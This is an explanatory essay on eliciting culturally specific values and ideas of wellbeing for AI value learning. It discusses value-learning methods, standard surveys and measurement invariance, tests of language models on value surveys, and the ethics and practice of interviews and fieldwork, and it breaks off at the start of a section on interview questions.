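# Eliciting culturally specific values and ideas of wellbeing for AI value learning

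## What is being elicited, and what a learning system needs from it

Value learning is the attempt to build an AI system that learns its goals or standards of conduct from evidence about what people value. It is a branch of AI alignment, the research on making AI systems act as people would want. Most current work concerns large language models. These programs learn to continue text from very large collections of writing, and developers then train them further, usually with human judgements, to behave as assistants.

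Such assistants have users all over the world, who don't all use the same categories to describe a good life. English words such as "happiness", "wellbeing" and "preference" often have no exact counterpart in another language. Eliciting values means finding out from people, in their own terms, what they care about. Anthropologists, linguists and psychologists had methods for this long before anyone wanted to train a machine on the results. The newer problem is to train a system on their findings without reinterpreting them through the everyday assumptions of English speakers.

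Alignment researchers mostly don't say what they mean by values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% named no particular group whose values the system should follow. These percentages call for some caution because the reviewers found the papers by following citations to four well-known papers on training from human feedback, which was likely to tilt the sample towards preferences. Pairs of annotators also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value at all. Still, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) also reports that researchers use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably.

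### Value, preference, norm and wellbeing

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria people use in choosing that are "not merely instrumental". They illustrate this with a choice like that of a woman picking a restaurant where she will meet a dear friend she has not seen for years. She checks that it is open only to make the plan work, but she also asks whether it allows the intimacy she wants with her friend, which is a value because it matters to her beyond the booking. More loosely, a value is what a person or group treats as worth upholding or pursuing for its own sake.

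The same dinner also illustrates preferences, norms and wellbeing. A preference is a ranking of one option over another, which a person may state or show by choosing. She prefers noodles to pizza. A norm is a shared rule or expectation that guides behaviour, such as the rule in her circle that whoever invites also pays. She may follow that rule without caring about it. Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person. Getting her noodles and paying as expected don't guarantee it, since she could still go home lonelier than she came.

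Theorists disagree about whether wellbeing is distinct from preference satisfaction. On one view, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she prefers. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that this view gives no way to distinguish compulsive scrolling from something good for the person who scrolls, since she chose it. They point to an alternative by London and Heidari, who define wellbeing by capabilities and functionings, roughly what a person is able to do and to be. Both accounts come from theorists and don't settle how a speaker of another language would describe a life that goes well, so "wellbeing" is best treated as a label for a topic, without assuming that every language has the concept.

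How researchers define a value affects how they elicit it. Many follow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who treats values as beliefs about desirable ends or conduct, which people rank by importance. A researcher who uses this definition will ask people to rate a list of values, while one who thinks of values as criteria for choosing will ask about a particular choice, such as where to eat.

### Three kinds of value learning

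A learning system gets some record of the woman's evening, and different kinds of value learning need different records.

One kind of learning system works from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores situations, and the system learns to act in ways that earn high scores. In inverse reinforcement learning, the algorithm takes sequences of situations and actions and estimates a reward function under which those actions would have been the best ones. It needs recorded behaviour and, in many versions, a list of features to which reward can attach. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) notes a difficulty with this method, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, someone might book a table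 at a noodle restaurant because they like noodles, have a tight budget, or want a quiet table.

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tried this with cultural groups. In their study, 300 US residents, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, played a cooking game in which they could give up time to pass onions to a neighbour with a worse kitchen. In the first round, Latino players shared 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, against 0.14 for White players. Agents that learned from each group's play kept that ordering in rearranged kitchens and in a simulated donation task. The study demonstrates the technique but provides only thin evidence about values. The researchers built the features by hand, collected nothing on what players believed or intended, and found a significant group difference only in the first round. Players who received help from a computer-controlled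 partner in the second round then shared about twice as much in the third, so one generous partner could change the behaviour from which the algorithm infers a group's values.

A second kind learns from people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. Developers use those choices to train a reward model that scores outputs, then use its scores to train the assistant. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, needs a large set of comparisons. It has worked on very large models, and it lets people judge answers they could not have written. But each choice gives the system little information. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) points out that a choice leaves out the person's reasons, how strong their preference was, whether they were thinking of themselves or of the public good, and anything they care about that neither response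 contained.

Defenders of preferences can answer part of this by cleaning the data. Economists already propose discarding choices that people make under addiction, or correcting for bias. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone must first decide which choices count as distorted, and preferences alone cannot settle that. Their reply is stronger across cultures. A daughter who defers to her parents' choice of restaurant may be giving way to pressure or acting on a value, and somebody has to ask her which it is, because collecting more comparisons won't show it.

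The third kind works from written principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, developers write a short list of principles in ordinary language, and a model applies them to produce comparisons for training. The system needs the text and a model to interpret it. Anyone can read the list, and the method needs less human labelling, but it can be unclear what a principle requires in a given case. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam, where "be helpful" could mean supplying them, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind them. Principles written with the public's help can be even vaguer, and one such exercise produced "The AI should be fun". Translating a principle into English for the model adds another layer of interpretation, which the people who first expressed it may never see.

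Whichever record they use, designers optimise a formula that stands in for what people value. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that robust alignment therefore requires linguistic communication, since people with complicated aims bring them into line by talking. His argument is philosophical, and he allows a weaker version in which language is only highly valuable. Even the weaker version justifies asking people as well as watching them. What designers learn then depends on whose words people answer in.

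### Insider and outsider categories

Anthropologists distinguish insider (emic) categories, which the people under study use themselves, from outsider (etic) categories, which the researcher brings. In the trust game, a standard economics experiment, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to send back. Economists read the amounts as a measure of trust, which is an outsider category. Cronk found that Maasai men in East Africa played differently when he framed the game in terms of a local gift-giving tradition, an insider category. Oliveira and colleagues cite this result as a caution about learning values from one narrow task.

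It is hard to compare two groups without outsider categories, but these categories become a problem when the researcher fixes the list before asking anyone. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, for instance, start with a fixed set of value labels for the situation at hand. Their algorithms then learn what each label means in practice and how much weight each person gives it. A value missing from the labels can receive no weight, however much people care about it. Comparisons between options have the same weakness, though it is harder to see. The possible comparisons are endless, so someone has to select a few. Edelman and colleagues note that a designer who wants to find out whether people value integrity must already know which trade-offs would reveal it.

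A ready-made list fell somewhat short in a study by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale. They analysed 1,500 free-text answers from English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries on how an AI system should behave, using an existing coding scheme derived from Schwartz's theory. The scheme covered a reasonable share of the answers, but they had to alter three codes and add two, one for how human-like the system should seem and one for seeking a relationship with it. A questionnaire based on the original list would have omitted both topics, and its results would probably have looked complete.

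In the free answers, people also used one word for different things. "Truthfulness" was the most common request, at 49%, but some respondents meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included. This evidence is modest because two human coders reached only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and the question concerned chatbots, not how to live. But these differences appeared even though everyone answered in English, and a word's meaning has more room to vary across languages.

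Taylor's definition deserves the same suspicion. Its distinction between what serves a purpose and what matters for itself is an outsider's category until someone shows that local speakers make it. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the distinction is somewhat vague, even where it originated.

### What "culture" refers to

Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, define culture as the collective ideas, shared language and social practices that arise and change as people in a society interact. This definition doesn't mention national borders, but when they surveyed 127 publications on culture in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language), they found that most work separates cultures by country or standard language. Country is a poor guide because practices vary within it. They give the example of tofu pudding, which is typically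 sweet in southern China and salty in the north. Language is also a poor guide where many cultures share one, as *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) observes of English and Portuguese.

Survey researchers have long disagreed about how much values depend on country. Fischer and Schwartz hold that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues argue that nations are powerful cultural units. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It compares the answers of 50,116 people in 30 countries, nearly all European, with those of ten language models to find what predicts how closely a person agrees with a model. Country alone accounted for between 7% and 28% of the variation in agreement, depending on the model, which was at least as much as 15 personal characteristics combined, including education,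 income and religion. On a narrower set of 21 questions about basic values, country accounted for less of the variation for most models.

Both camps can find support here, and which one looks right depends a good deal on the choice of questions. The scores measure agreement with chatbots, not values. Even so, country and personal characteristics together never explained more than 43% of the variation. A sample with a quota for each country may be better than none, but a designer cannot infer from it what any one person in it cares about.

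People within one culture disagree for different reasons, which call for different treatment. Some live in different circumstances. Klingefjord and colleagues contrast a single person with someone in a family of twelve, and each may hold values that suit their life. Some have changed their minds with experience. Others share an abstract value but draw opposite conclusions from it. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) describes two people who both want what is good for their community, one of whom defends a polluting factory because it brings jobs while the other opposes it. A survey item on "the good of the community" would record them as agreeing.

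### The order of work

Klingefjord and colleagues divide the task into eliciting values, reconciling them and training a model, but leave the training for later work. Tzeng and Dignum also include modelling values and checking the outcome. Work across languages requires a further step, establishing what the words mean. Information about people's values can be lost at each of these six steps.

1. Elicit. Researchers gather what people say and do about the things that matter to them. A closed list shuts out whatever its author did not think of, and quick open questions have limits too: the answers that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied averaged 40 words, which they treat as "top of mind" and not as considered views.

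2. Define. Researchers state what each local word means. The easy mistake is to write down the nearest English word and carry on as if it were the definition. One remedy is to paraphrase the word in semantic primes, a small set of simple meanings that some linguists claim every language has.

3. Represent. The definitions have to take a form that a computer can store and a person can still recognise. Reasons and circumstances tend to drop out here. "Honesty" as a single label hides the difference between someone who attends to the limits of her evidence and someone who attends to whether her words feel true to herself.

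4. Reconcile. Designers combine many people's values into an alignment target, the data structure that training is meant to make a model satisfy. Averaging loses the knowledge of which value suits which situation. A moral graph, which links values that participants judge wiser than others in a given context, is one attempt to keep it.

5. Train. Developers turn the target into an objective and optimise it. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked annotators to consider helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and then folded their judgements into a single reward signal, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale recount. A careful definition from step 2 can disappear into one number in the same way.

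6. Check. Tzeng and Dignum separate verification, which asks whether the system correctly incorporates the values someone specified, from validation, which asks whether its decisions fit what people value. A system can pass the one and fail the other if the specification was wrong from the start. Familiar surveys are a weak test of either, because a model may have met both the questions and the published results in its training text, a worry that Wightman and colleagues raise about the widely used World Values Survey. And if the testers reuse the word list from step 1, a value that the list left out will be missing from the test as well.

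## Deciding whether a standard questionnaire will do

The easiest way to elicit values is to use answers that somebody has already collected. Social scientists have asked people about their values and their satisfaction with life for decades, in most of the world's countries, and AI researchers often reuse their questions. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 earlier studies that put such questions to language models, nine of which used the World Values Survey. Whether a survey like this is good enough depends on what the designer wants to learn and whether the questions mean the same thing to everyone who answers them.

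### The usual instruments

Schwartz's value surveys ask people how much they care about a fixed set of values. In the original version, respondents rate each of 57 values, including "pleasure", "inner harmony" and "meaning in life", as a guiding principle in their own life. A later version, better suited to people with little schooling, describes a person in a sentence or two and asks respondents how much they resemble that person. Both versions produce a short profile of weights that a program can use directly. Schwartz also defined seven orientations for comparing whole cultures.

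The World Values Survey is broader. Researchers have run it in waves since 1981. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) counts 259 questions in the seventh wave, which interviewers carried out in local languages between 2017 and 2021. People answer many of the questions with a number, such as rating how justifiable abortion is from 1 to 10. Between 1,200 and 3,036 people took part in each of the six countries whose data Libovický used. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed some of the answers into a well-known map with two axes, one running from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular-rational values.

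The Cantril ladder is a single question that asks people to picture a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom the worst, and say which step they stand on. The polling company Gallup asks this question in more than 140 countries every year, and the World Happiness Report ranks countries by the answers. *The Cantril Ladder as a Measure of Well-Being and Life Satisfaction* gives the usual cut-offs, with 4 or below counting as "suffering" and 7 or above as "thriving". The ladder measures how people rate their lives but doesn't record what they were thinking of when they chose a step.

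All three reach far more people than fieldworkers could interview, their fixed wording makes it possible to compare countries, and their data cost an AI developer almost nothing. Cost matters to governments too, and in What Works Wellbeing's *Culture and Health*, Nils Fietje of the World Health Organization's European office recounts that member states were already complaining about the burden of reporting. The experts his office consulted nonetheless wanted more research before anyone treated life-satisfaction scores as comparable across cultures.

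Skidelsky, in *What can we learn from happiness surveys?*, defends surveys, with qualifications, by comparing them to thermometers. The first thermometers had to agree broadly with what people could feel by hand, or nobody would have had reason to think they measured temperature. They could then register differences too fine for a hand to feel. Similarly, everyone knows that unemployment and divorce make people unhappy, and surveys can show that unemployment does about 20% more damage than divorce. This defence seems weaker when a questionnaire's designer doesn't know the culture, because it relies on a prior sense of what a happy person looks like, which that designer lacks.

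### Translation and back-translation

Survey teams usually check a translated questionnaire by having a second translator, who has not seen the original, translate it back into English. The team then compares the two English versions and revises the translation wherever they differ. This catches omissions, mistakes and mistranslated idioms.

Back-translation can also miss a difference in meaning. Suppose the question is "How happy are you?" The first translator picks the nearest Polish word for "happy", and the second translates it back as "happy", so the two English versions match. But the linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues, as Skidelsky recounts, that English speakers use "happy" more freely and lightly than Poles use its counterpart, so English people might report more happiness than Poles without feeling any happier. Back-translation doesn't catch this because it compares only the English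 versions, and nobody has to check how Poles use the Polish word.

Cognitive interviews are a better check than back-translation. A researcher asks a few local speakers to explain the question in their own words and say what they had in mind when they chose an answer. This takes longer, but it tests how respondents understand the question, and the survey depends on that understanding.

A comparison between cultures can still be useful when the words are inexact. Biswas-Diener (2022), in *Wellbeing research needs more cultural approaches*, describes a study of emotion in Japan, India and the United States in which he and his colleagues added local emotion words to a standard list that included joy, worry and guilt. When they grouped the answers statistically, the local emotions clustered with the pleasant or unpleasant ones, as expected. The participants were students, and the distinction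 between pleasant and unpleasant is very coarse, but a standard list may be enough for a designer who needs only that distinction.

### Measurement invariance

Even with a perfect translation, two groups may use the same scale differently. Psychologists describe the problem with a simple model of how a person arrives at an answer:

x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is the answer and η is what the researcher wants to measure, such as how satisfied the person really is. The loading λ is how far the answer moves when η rises by one point. The intercept τ captures any constant tendency to answer high or low, and ε is random noise.

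A questionnaire has measurement invariance when people with the same η have the same distribution of answers x, whatever their group g. *Position* (2025) cites the psychometrician William Meredith's formal version, which in the notation used here is F(x | η, g) = F(x | η). Researchers usually test for weaker versions in steps, using several questions about the same thing.

| Level | What has to match across groups | What a researcher can then compare |
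|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same questions hang together as measures of the same thing | Whether the concept has roughly the same structure |
| Metric | The loadings λ as well | How strongly η goes with other things, such as income |
| Scalar | The intercepts τ as well | Group averages |

Suppose that two groups are equally satisfied with their lives, with a true mean of 6, and that λ is 1 in both. Group A has an intercept of 0. In group B it is bad manners to boast, so people shade their answers down and the intercept is −0.8. Noise averages out, which leaves:

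- Group A: 0 + 1 × 6 = 6.0
- Group B: −0.8 + 1 × 6 = 5.2

The researcher records a gap of 0.8 points where there is none. That would be a large error, because 0.4 points on a life-satisfaction scale is comparable to the effect of losing a job or getting married (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*). An AI system that allocated help by these scores would give group B too much.

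Because the loadings are equal, metric invariance holds and some comparisons are still valid, such as whether income matters more to satisfaction in group A than in group B. This comparison would not be valid if people in group B also avoided the ends of the scale, so that their loading, λ, was 0.5. A real improvement of two points would then raise their answers by only one.

A statistical test can detect the modesty norm if the norm lowers people's answers about their achievements but not about their housing, because the intercepts then shift unevenly. If the norm lowers every answer by the same 0.8, the data look exactly as they would if group B were less satisfied, and the questionnaire passes the scalar test. A single question like the ladder can't be tested this way, because one average cannot separate τ from η. Researchers can partly check for the norm by asking both groups to rate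 the same fictional lives and seeing whether group B rates them lower too, but this misses a norm that applies only to talking about oneself.

Survey researchers disagree about how much failures of invariance matter. *GYROval* (2026) summarises their dispute over an index of "emancipative values" that Welzel built from World Values Survey answers. Sokolov found that the index lacks invariance across countries and that only one part of it, on matters such as abortion and divorce, is equivalent. Welzel replies that strict invariance is too much to ask. He argues that where a country's average lies near the end of a scale, answers bunch together and correlate less for arithmetical reasons, even if people understand the questions. He also points out that country scores on the index still correlate with outside conditions as they should. Meuleman and colleagues defend the invariance requirement.

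Welzel's reply is reasonable for someone who wants to rank countries and relate the ranking to, say, their institutions, but it is less useful for someone building an alignment target. An index can correlate with democracy across 80 countries even when its questions mean different things to people in several of them. A model trained on those answers will learn the wrong thing about those people.

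### What the ladder makes people think of

Invariance only requires that groups interpret a question alike. If everyone interprets it in the same unintended way, the question can be invariant and still measure the wrong thing.

Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024), in *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, tested for this within one language. They randomly assigned 1,581 British adults to five versions of the question. The first was the original ladder. The second removed the ladder, and the third also removed the words "bottom" and "top". The last two had no ladder either, and asked people to rate their lives against "the happiest" or "the most harmonious" life instead of the best possible one. After answering, everyone wrote five short descriptions of what each end of the scale meant to them and said which level they would like to be at.

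When people described the top of the original ladder, 17.3% of their words were on standard word lists for power and money. Removing the ladder lowered that share by 6.0 percentage points, and removing both the ladder and the words "bottom" and "top" lowered it by 10.3. People who saw the original version wrote about being rich, while those who saw no ladder wrote more about financial security, health and family. The original drew 3.3 times as many power and money words as the harmony version. Scores on the original were also more strongly associated with people's sense of their own social rank, with a standardised coefficient of 0.54, compared with 0.35 for the harmony version.

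Not everyone wanted to reach the top, either. The average preferred level was 8.4 on the original ladder and 8.9 without the picture. A majority did not choose 10 in any version, although 10 stood for the best life they could have. Analysts who read a 7 as three points short of what someone wants are therefore assuming that the person wants a 10, which many respondents did not.

The experiment shows that the ladder's framing affects what comes to mind, but the ladder can still be useful. Most of the words people wrote were unrelated to power or money, and the overall difference between the ladder and no-ladder descriptions was modest. The researchers ran the first two versions in February 2022 and the other three in March, so the comparison with harmony was not fully randomised. All the participants were British. Nilsson and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger where people value harmony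 and modesty more, which is plausible but untested here.

### How much happiness people want

People outside Britain have answered a related question, about how much happiness is ideal. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (Krys, Kostoula and colleagues, 2024) combined two data sets, one with 7,167 people in 41 countries and the other with 12,819 in 49. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Participants filled in a standard life-satisfaction scale, with statements such as "I am satisfied with my life", first for themselves and then as they thought an ideal or perfect person would.

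In the larger data set, 86% of Germans and 84% of Icelanders put the ideal at "very happy" or higher. In Bhutan, Ghana, Nigeria, Japan and Pakistan, at least 70% chose a lower level, including 81.5% in Bhutan. Countries in northwestern Europe averaged 7.45 on the 9-point scale, compared with 6.51 elsewhere. Across the data set, 97% of participants wanted the ideal person to be at least a little happy, but only about 15% chose the maximum. About a quarter of all participants were below the maximum themselves and did not want to be happier.

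Ideal and actual happiness are closely correlated across countries, so lower actual happiness may partly explain why poorer countries set lower ideals. But after Krys and colleagues controlled for actual happiness, ideals still rose with a combined index of how WEIRD a country was (a partial correlation of 0.51). Latin Americans, for example, report high happiness but set lower ideals than northwestern Europeans do.

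The pattern might also come from how people use scales. Krys and colleagues reply that extreme answers are more common in less developed countries, which should have raised reported ideals there and worked against their finding. This addresses extreme answering but not modesty. A norm that lowers what people say about their own satisfaction could also lower what they say about an ideal person's. People in different countries may also picture the "perfect person" differently, for example as saintly or as successful. The exact percentages are therefore less trustworthy than the broad finding that many people don't regard maximum happiness as the goal.

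This is awkward for any AI system that treats wellbeing as a score to maximise. If a woman in Thimphu rates her satisfaction at 6 and thinks 6 is about right, the system will treat her rating as a shortfall and try to raise it. Someone would have to ask her what else she wants from life to discover the mistake, because more ratings on the same scale would not reveal it.

### Putting the questions to language models

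AI researchers mostly use these surveys to test models. They give a model a survey question, often telling it to answer as a person from a certain country, and compare its answer with what people there said. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), for example, tests four models this way on 101 World Values Survey questions in 13 combinations of language and country.

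The best-known result is that models resemble Westerners. In 2024, Tao and colleagues used ten questions to place five of OpenAI's GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, and all five landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models, including several from China and one built for Arabic speakers. Two models refused too many questions to be placed, and the other ten all landed in the self-expression half of the map. So the general direction of the earlier result holds, at least for these ten questions asked in English.

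A model's exact position is another matter. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad added up how much the answer varied when they reran the same prompt and when they reworded the instructions, then divided by how much the models differed from one another:

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

In 49 of 117 cases the ratio was above 1, so the noise was larger than the differences between models. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. The test is deliberately strict, and its formula measures "culture" as the spread between models, so the ratio can be high simply because the models give similar answers. But a claim that one model is more Swedish than another needs more precision than this. Refusals also remove some of the most informative questions. Llama 3.1 refused to answer questions about homosexuality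 and abortion, on which countries differ a great deal.

A model can also match people's average answers without matching how those answers go together. People who want religion to have a larger role in society, for example, are more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. To test whether models reproduce such links, Libovický calculated how every answer correlated with every other, first across people and then across repeated runs of a model. In one set-up, a small Mistral model's answers were about as close to the American averages as some Western countries are to each other. But its pattern of correlations was 1.62 away from the American one, while the distances between human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Libovický tested only four fairly small models, but any study that scores each question separately will miss this kind of mismatch.

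A more basic doubt is whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in a model as in a person. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality and risk questionnaires to 56 models. They attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to a tendency to favour one end of the scale or one labelled option whatever the question, compared with 9–16% in people. Questionnaires often include reversed items, so that a cautious person agrees with some statements and disagrees with their opposites. *GYROval* reports that, in the same work, scores on the two sorts of item correlated at between −0.69 and −0.82 in people, as they should, but at between +0.61 and +0.81 in models, so models that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too. Value surveys might fare better than personality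 tests, but it isn't safe to assume so.

The same ambiguity arises when a model's answers change with the language of the question. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) found that in 43 of 112 categories, scores in other languages differed from the English ones by 5% to 20.2%. This could mean that a model expresses different values in Arabic than in English, or equally that the translated question has a different intercept.

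Some researchers go further and use models in place of respondents, which would be convenient where surveys are expensive. Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this with World Values Survey data on 64,000 people in 64 countries. They gave four models each person's country, income, health and other details and had them predict the person's life satisfaction from 1 to 10. The models were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, against 1.37 for an ordinary regression, which had a slight advantage because it had been fitted to other answers from the same survey. More importantly, the models understated the differences between countries. After adjusting for personal circumstances, countries in the real data ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, while the models put most within half a point of it. The models also gave too little weight to how free people felt, and three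 of the four gave too much to education. All four are small or dated by now, but their predictions were worst for countries with little presence online, where a designer would most want a substitute for a survey.

Comparisons with survey data can therefore reveal a large mismatch, such as a model that gives Western answers when told to speak for Jordan. A close match is much weaker evidence, because it doesn't show that the model would act on those values or that the survey captured what Jordanians care about.

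### A rule for choosing

Biswas-Diener reports the anthropologist Neil Thin's distinction between asking "how happy are people?" and asking "how are people happy?" A questionnaire can answer only the first kind of question, about amounts, because whoever wrote it has already decided which topics the answers can cover.

His own work in Kolkata shows how the two fit together. Before surveying people in extreme poverty, he and Ed Diener spent a month in India interviewing taxi drivers, domestic workers, postal employees and others about happiness. They had planned to ask about satisfaction with income, food and housing, but after the interviews they added questions on privacy and crowding. Only through these added questions did they learn that, among people living on pavements and railway platforms, those who shared their patch with more people were more satisfied with life, the opposite of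 what they had expected.

A standard questionnaire will do if the designer wants to measure an amount or a number, speakers of each language already distinguish the concept being measured, and the evidence for invariance is strong enough for the intended comparison. Describing a single group requires only that its members understand the questions as intended. Comparing what satisfaction correlates with in two groups requires metric invariance. Comparing their average satisfaction requires scalar invariance and a separate reason to think that the difference isn't due to a way of answering that members of a group share.

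Designers are most likely to skip the condition about language, but checking it takes little effort. Using the method of Nilsson and colleagues, which took participants about five minutes or less, they can ask a few dozen speakers of each language to describe both ends of the scale and say where on it they would like to be. If the descriptions differ between groups or don't match what the designers meant, they should set the questionnaire aside and start with open interviews.

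## Open interviews and fieldwork

In an open interview, people answer at whatever length they like, and the interviewer follows up on what they raise. In fieldwork, a researcher also spends weeks or years where they live, watching and joining in. Both methods are slow, and neither produces numbers that a program can use directly. But they let people describe, in their own words, things the researcher hadn't thought to ask about.

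Translating a good questionnaire into more languages is no substitute. It improves the sample, but the ideas behind the questions remain Western, as Fowers (2021) argues in *Is There a “There” There?*

A designer needs this work to provide passages in the speakers' own language, each with a note of who was speaking and what occasion they had in mind.

### Whom to ask

At this stage researchers want the range of views more than the average, so a random sample is not always the best start. They look for people whose circumstances differ in ways that probably affect what they care about, such as women and men, landowners and labourers, or the devout and the indifferent. They also have to avoid claiming more than their sample supports. Mathews and Izquierdo, in *Anthropology, Happiness, and Well-Being*, describe research by Steve Derné, who found that young middle-class Indian men would rather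 have their fathers' guidance in choosing a wife than choose alone. Their sisters might disagree, so this finding doesn't support the broader claim that "Indians value parental guidance in marriage".

It also matters which member of a household answers. The title of White, Jha and Gaines (2012), *Don’t ask me; ask my husband*, comes from an Indian woman's reply to a researcher who asked if she was happy. The psychologist Harry Triandis cited her reply as a sign that people in the East sometimes see wellbeing as a social condition. But she may equally have been joking, or have thought it improper to discuss her marriage with a stranger. In their own fieldwork, White and her colleagues interviewed husbands and wives separately and included women who headed households alone.

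Leaders are the easiest people to find for interviews, and they are used to talking to outsiders. *Dialogues on happiness with the Guarani Mbyá in South America* draws on two years of contact with this Indigenous people but only four interviews, all with leaders. It concludes that *teko porã*, which translates loosely as happiness, is communal and not individual. Four interviews with leaders cannot show whether other Guarani Mbyá agree, and leaders have reasons to stress community, though the conclusion may well be right. Fowers's team has a similar problem because it relies on interviews with "cultural experts".

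Leaders and experts often know the most about a word's history and proper use, and in many places research requires their permission. Researchers can treat what leaders say as evidence of the group's official views, then talk in private with people the leaders did not choose about their own lives. If labourers or young women describe a good life differently from the leaders, both accounts belong in the record.

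Recruitment can also narrow the range of views. *Perspectives of Wellbeing Across Four Cultures* (2025) recruited 41 people from Australia, India, Chile and Russia, largely through social media, and required them to speak English. Their average age was 32. In Chile or India, English speakers who use Facebook and Instagram are probably the people whose views are already most common in a language model's training data.

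### Consent and control over the data

Anthropologists have a poor record here. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, writes that anthropologists developed their most influential concepts largely for colonial administrators, who wanted unfamiliar peoples classified in terms they could use. Later researchers' judgements also did harm. In 1972 Colin Turnbull described the Ik, a mountain people in Uganda, as "loveless" and recommended that the government relocate them, both to keep them from starving and to stop them from reproducing what he saw as an undesirable society. Many anthropologists were outraged, as Mathews and Izquierdo recount.

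A company that gathers villagers' values to train a commercial product is in an uncomfortably similar position. Schmer-Galunder replies that anthropologists are useful because they have spent most of a century working out what they got wrong, while AI researchers have barely begun. This is a good reason to learn from anthropologists, but it doesn't protect the villagers, who need a say in how their words are used.

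Individual consent is the minimum. Researchers explain what the study is for, who will see the answers, and that anyone may refuse or stop. Where few people can read, researchers can explain this aloud. If the answers are for AI training, researchers also have to explain that developers may use them to change a system with millions of users, and that one person's contribution is hard to remove once training is over. Participants therefore need a clear deadline for withdrawing.

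Individual consent also leaves out the group, although one person's account of a ceremony reveals something about everyone who takes part in it. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019 to deal with this. The letters stand for:

- Collective benefit: the community should gain something from the data, such as a system that works in its language.
- Authority to control: Indigenous peoples decide, through their own institutions, who may collect, hold and reuse data about them.
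- Responsibility: those who use the data have to show how their work supports the community.
- Ethics: the community's rights and wellbeing come first for as long as the data exist, including in uses that nobody has yet planned.

The Alliance meant these principles to complement the rules of the open-data movement, which focus on making data easy to find and reuse but barely address who should control it. In practice, researchers collecting values need a written agreement with the community before the first interview. It should specify who stores the recordings, whether exact quotations may enter a training set, whether the developer may pass them on, and what happens if the community later objects.

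Even anonymity is open to negotiation. According to *Wellbeing in Developing Countries*, which records a large study described below, the researchers gave their field sites false names everywhere except in Ethiopia, where the team followed a procedure agreed locally.

Authority to control raises the problem of elites again, because an institution that can veto a data set can also silence members who disagree with it. A research team can ask the institution for permission to work and still keep individual interviews confidential from it, although this won't always be acceptable. Trust can also make it harder for people to refuse. In the Indian villages where White and her colleagues worked, people were ready to talk largely because they thought well of Chaupal, a local organisation that supported the research, so some may have found it awkward to say no.

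### Choosing a language and an interviewer

*Four Cultures* held every interview in English because the language of an interview can influence how people describe wellbeing, which would have made countries harder to compare. But this also meant that a Russian participant's ordinary words for a good life could not appear in the results.

Interviewers can elicit insider categories better by using the language people speak at home and keeping important words untranslated in the transcript. Thin (2018), in *Qualitative Approaches to Culture and Well-Being*, gives an example from research in Bolivia. Aymara has no word for happiness, and its speakers mainly discuss how good life is in terms of *suma jakaña*, which concerns the household, or *suma qamaña*, which concerns the community or nation. An interpreter who translated both as "happiness" would erase this distinction before the analysis began.

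Interpreters also introduce bias by shortening long answers and tidying up contradictions, and they may make a neighbour sound more respectable than she did. A second speaker of the language can translate some of the recordings independently, and the team can then discuss the differences with both translators.

In *The Ethical Imperative of Qualitative Methods*, White and Jha (2014) describe hiring local people as peer researchers, three in Zambia and four in India. The peer researchers interpreted, helped to test the questions and stayed throughout the fieldwork. The whole team met twice a week to discuss problems, and a research officer spent time with each local researcher. Local interviewers understand jokes and allusions that a visitor would miss. But people may hold back from someone they will meet again, and a local interviewer may not think to ask about what everyone there already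 knows. Pairing a local interviewer with an outsider partly makes up for the weaknesses of each.

### Questions that let people supply the categories

An interviewer who opens with the word "wellbeing" introduces a category she was supposed to learn from the people she interviews. James Spradley's textbook *The Ethnographic Interview* (1979) describes three kinds of question that help avoid this.

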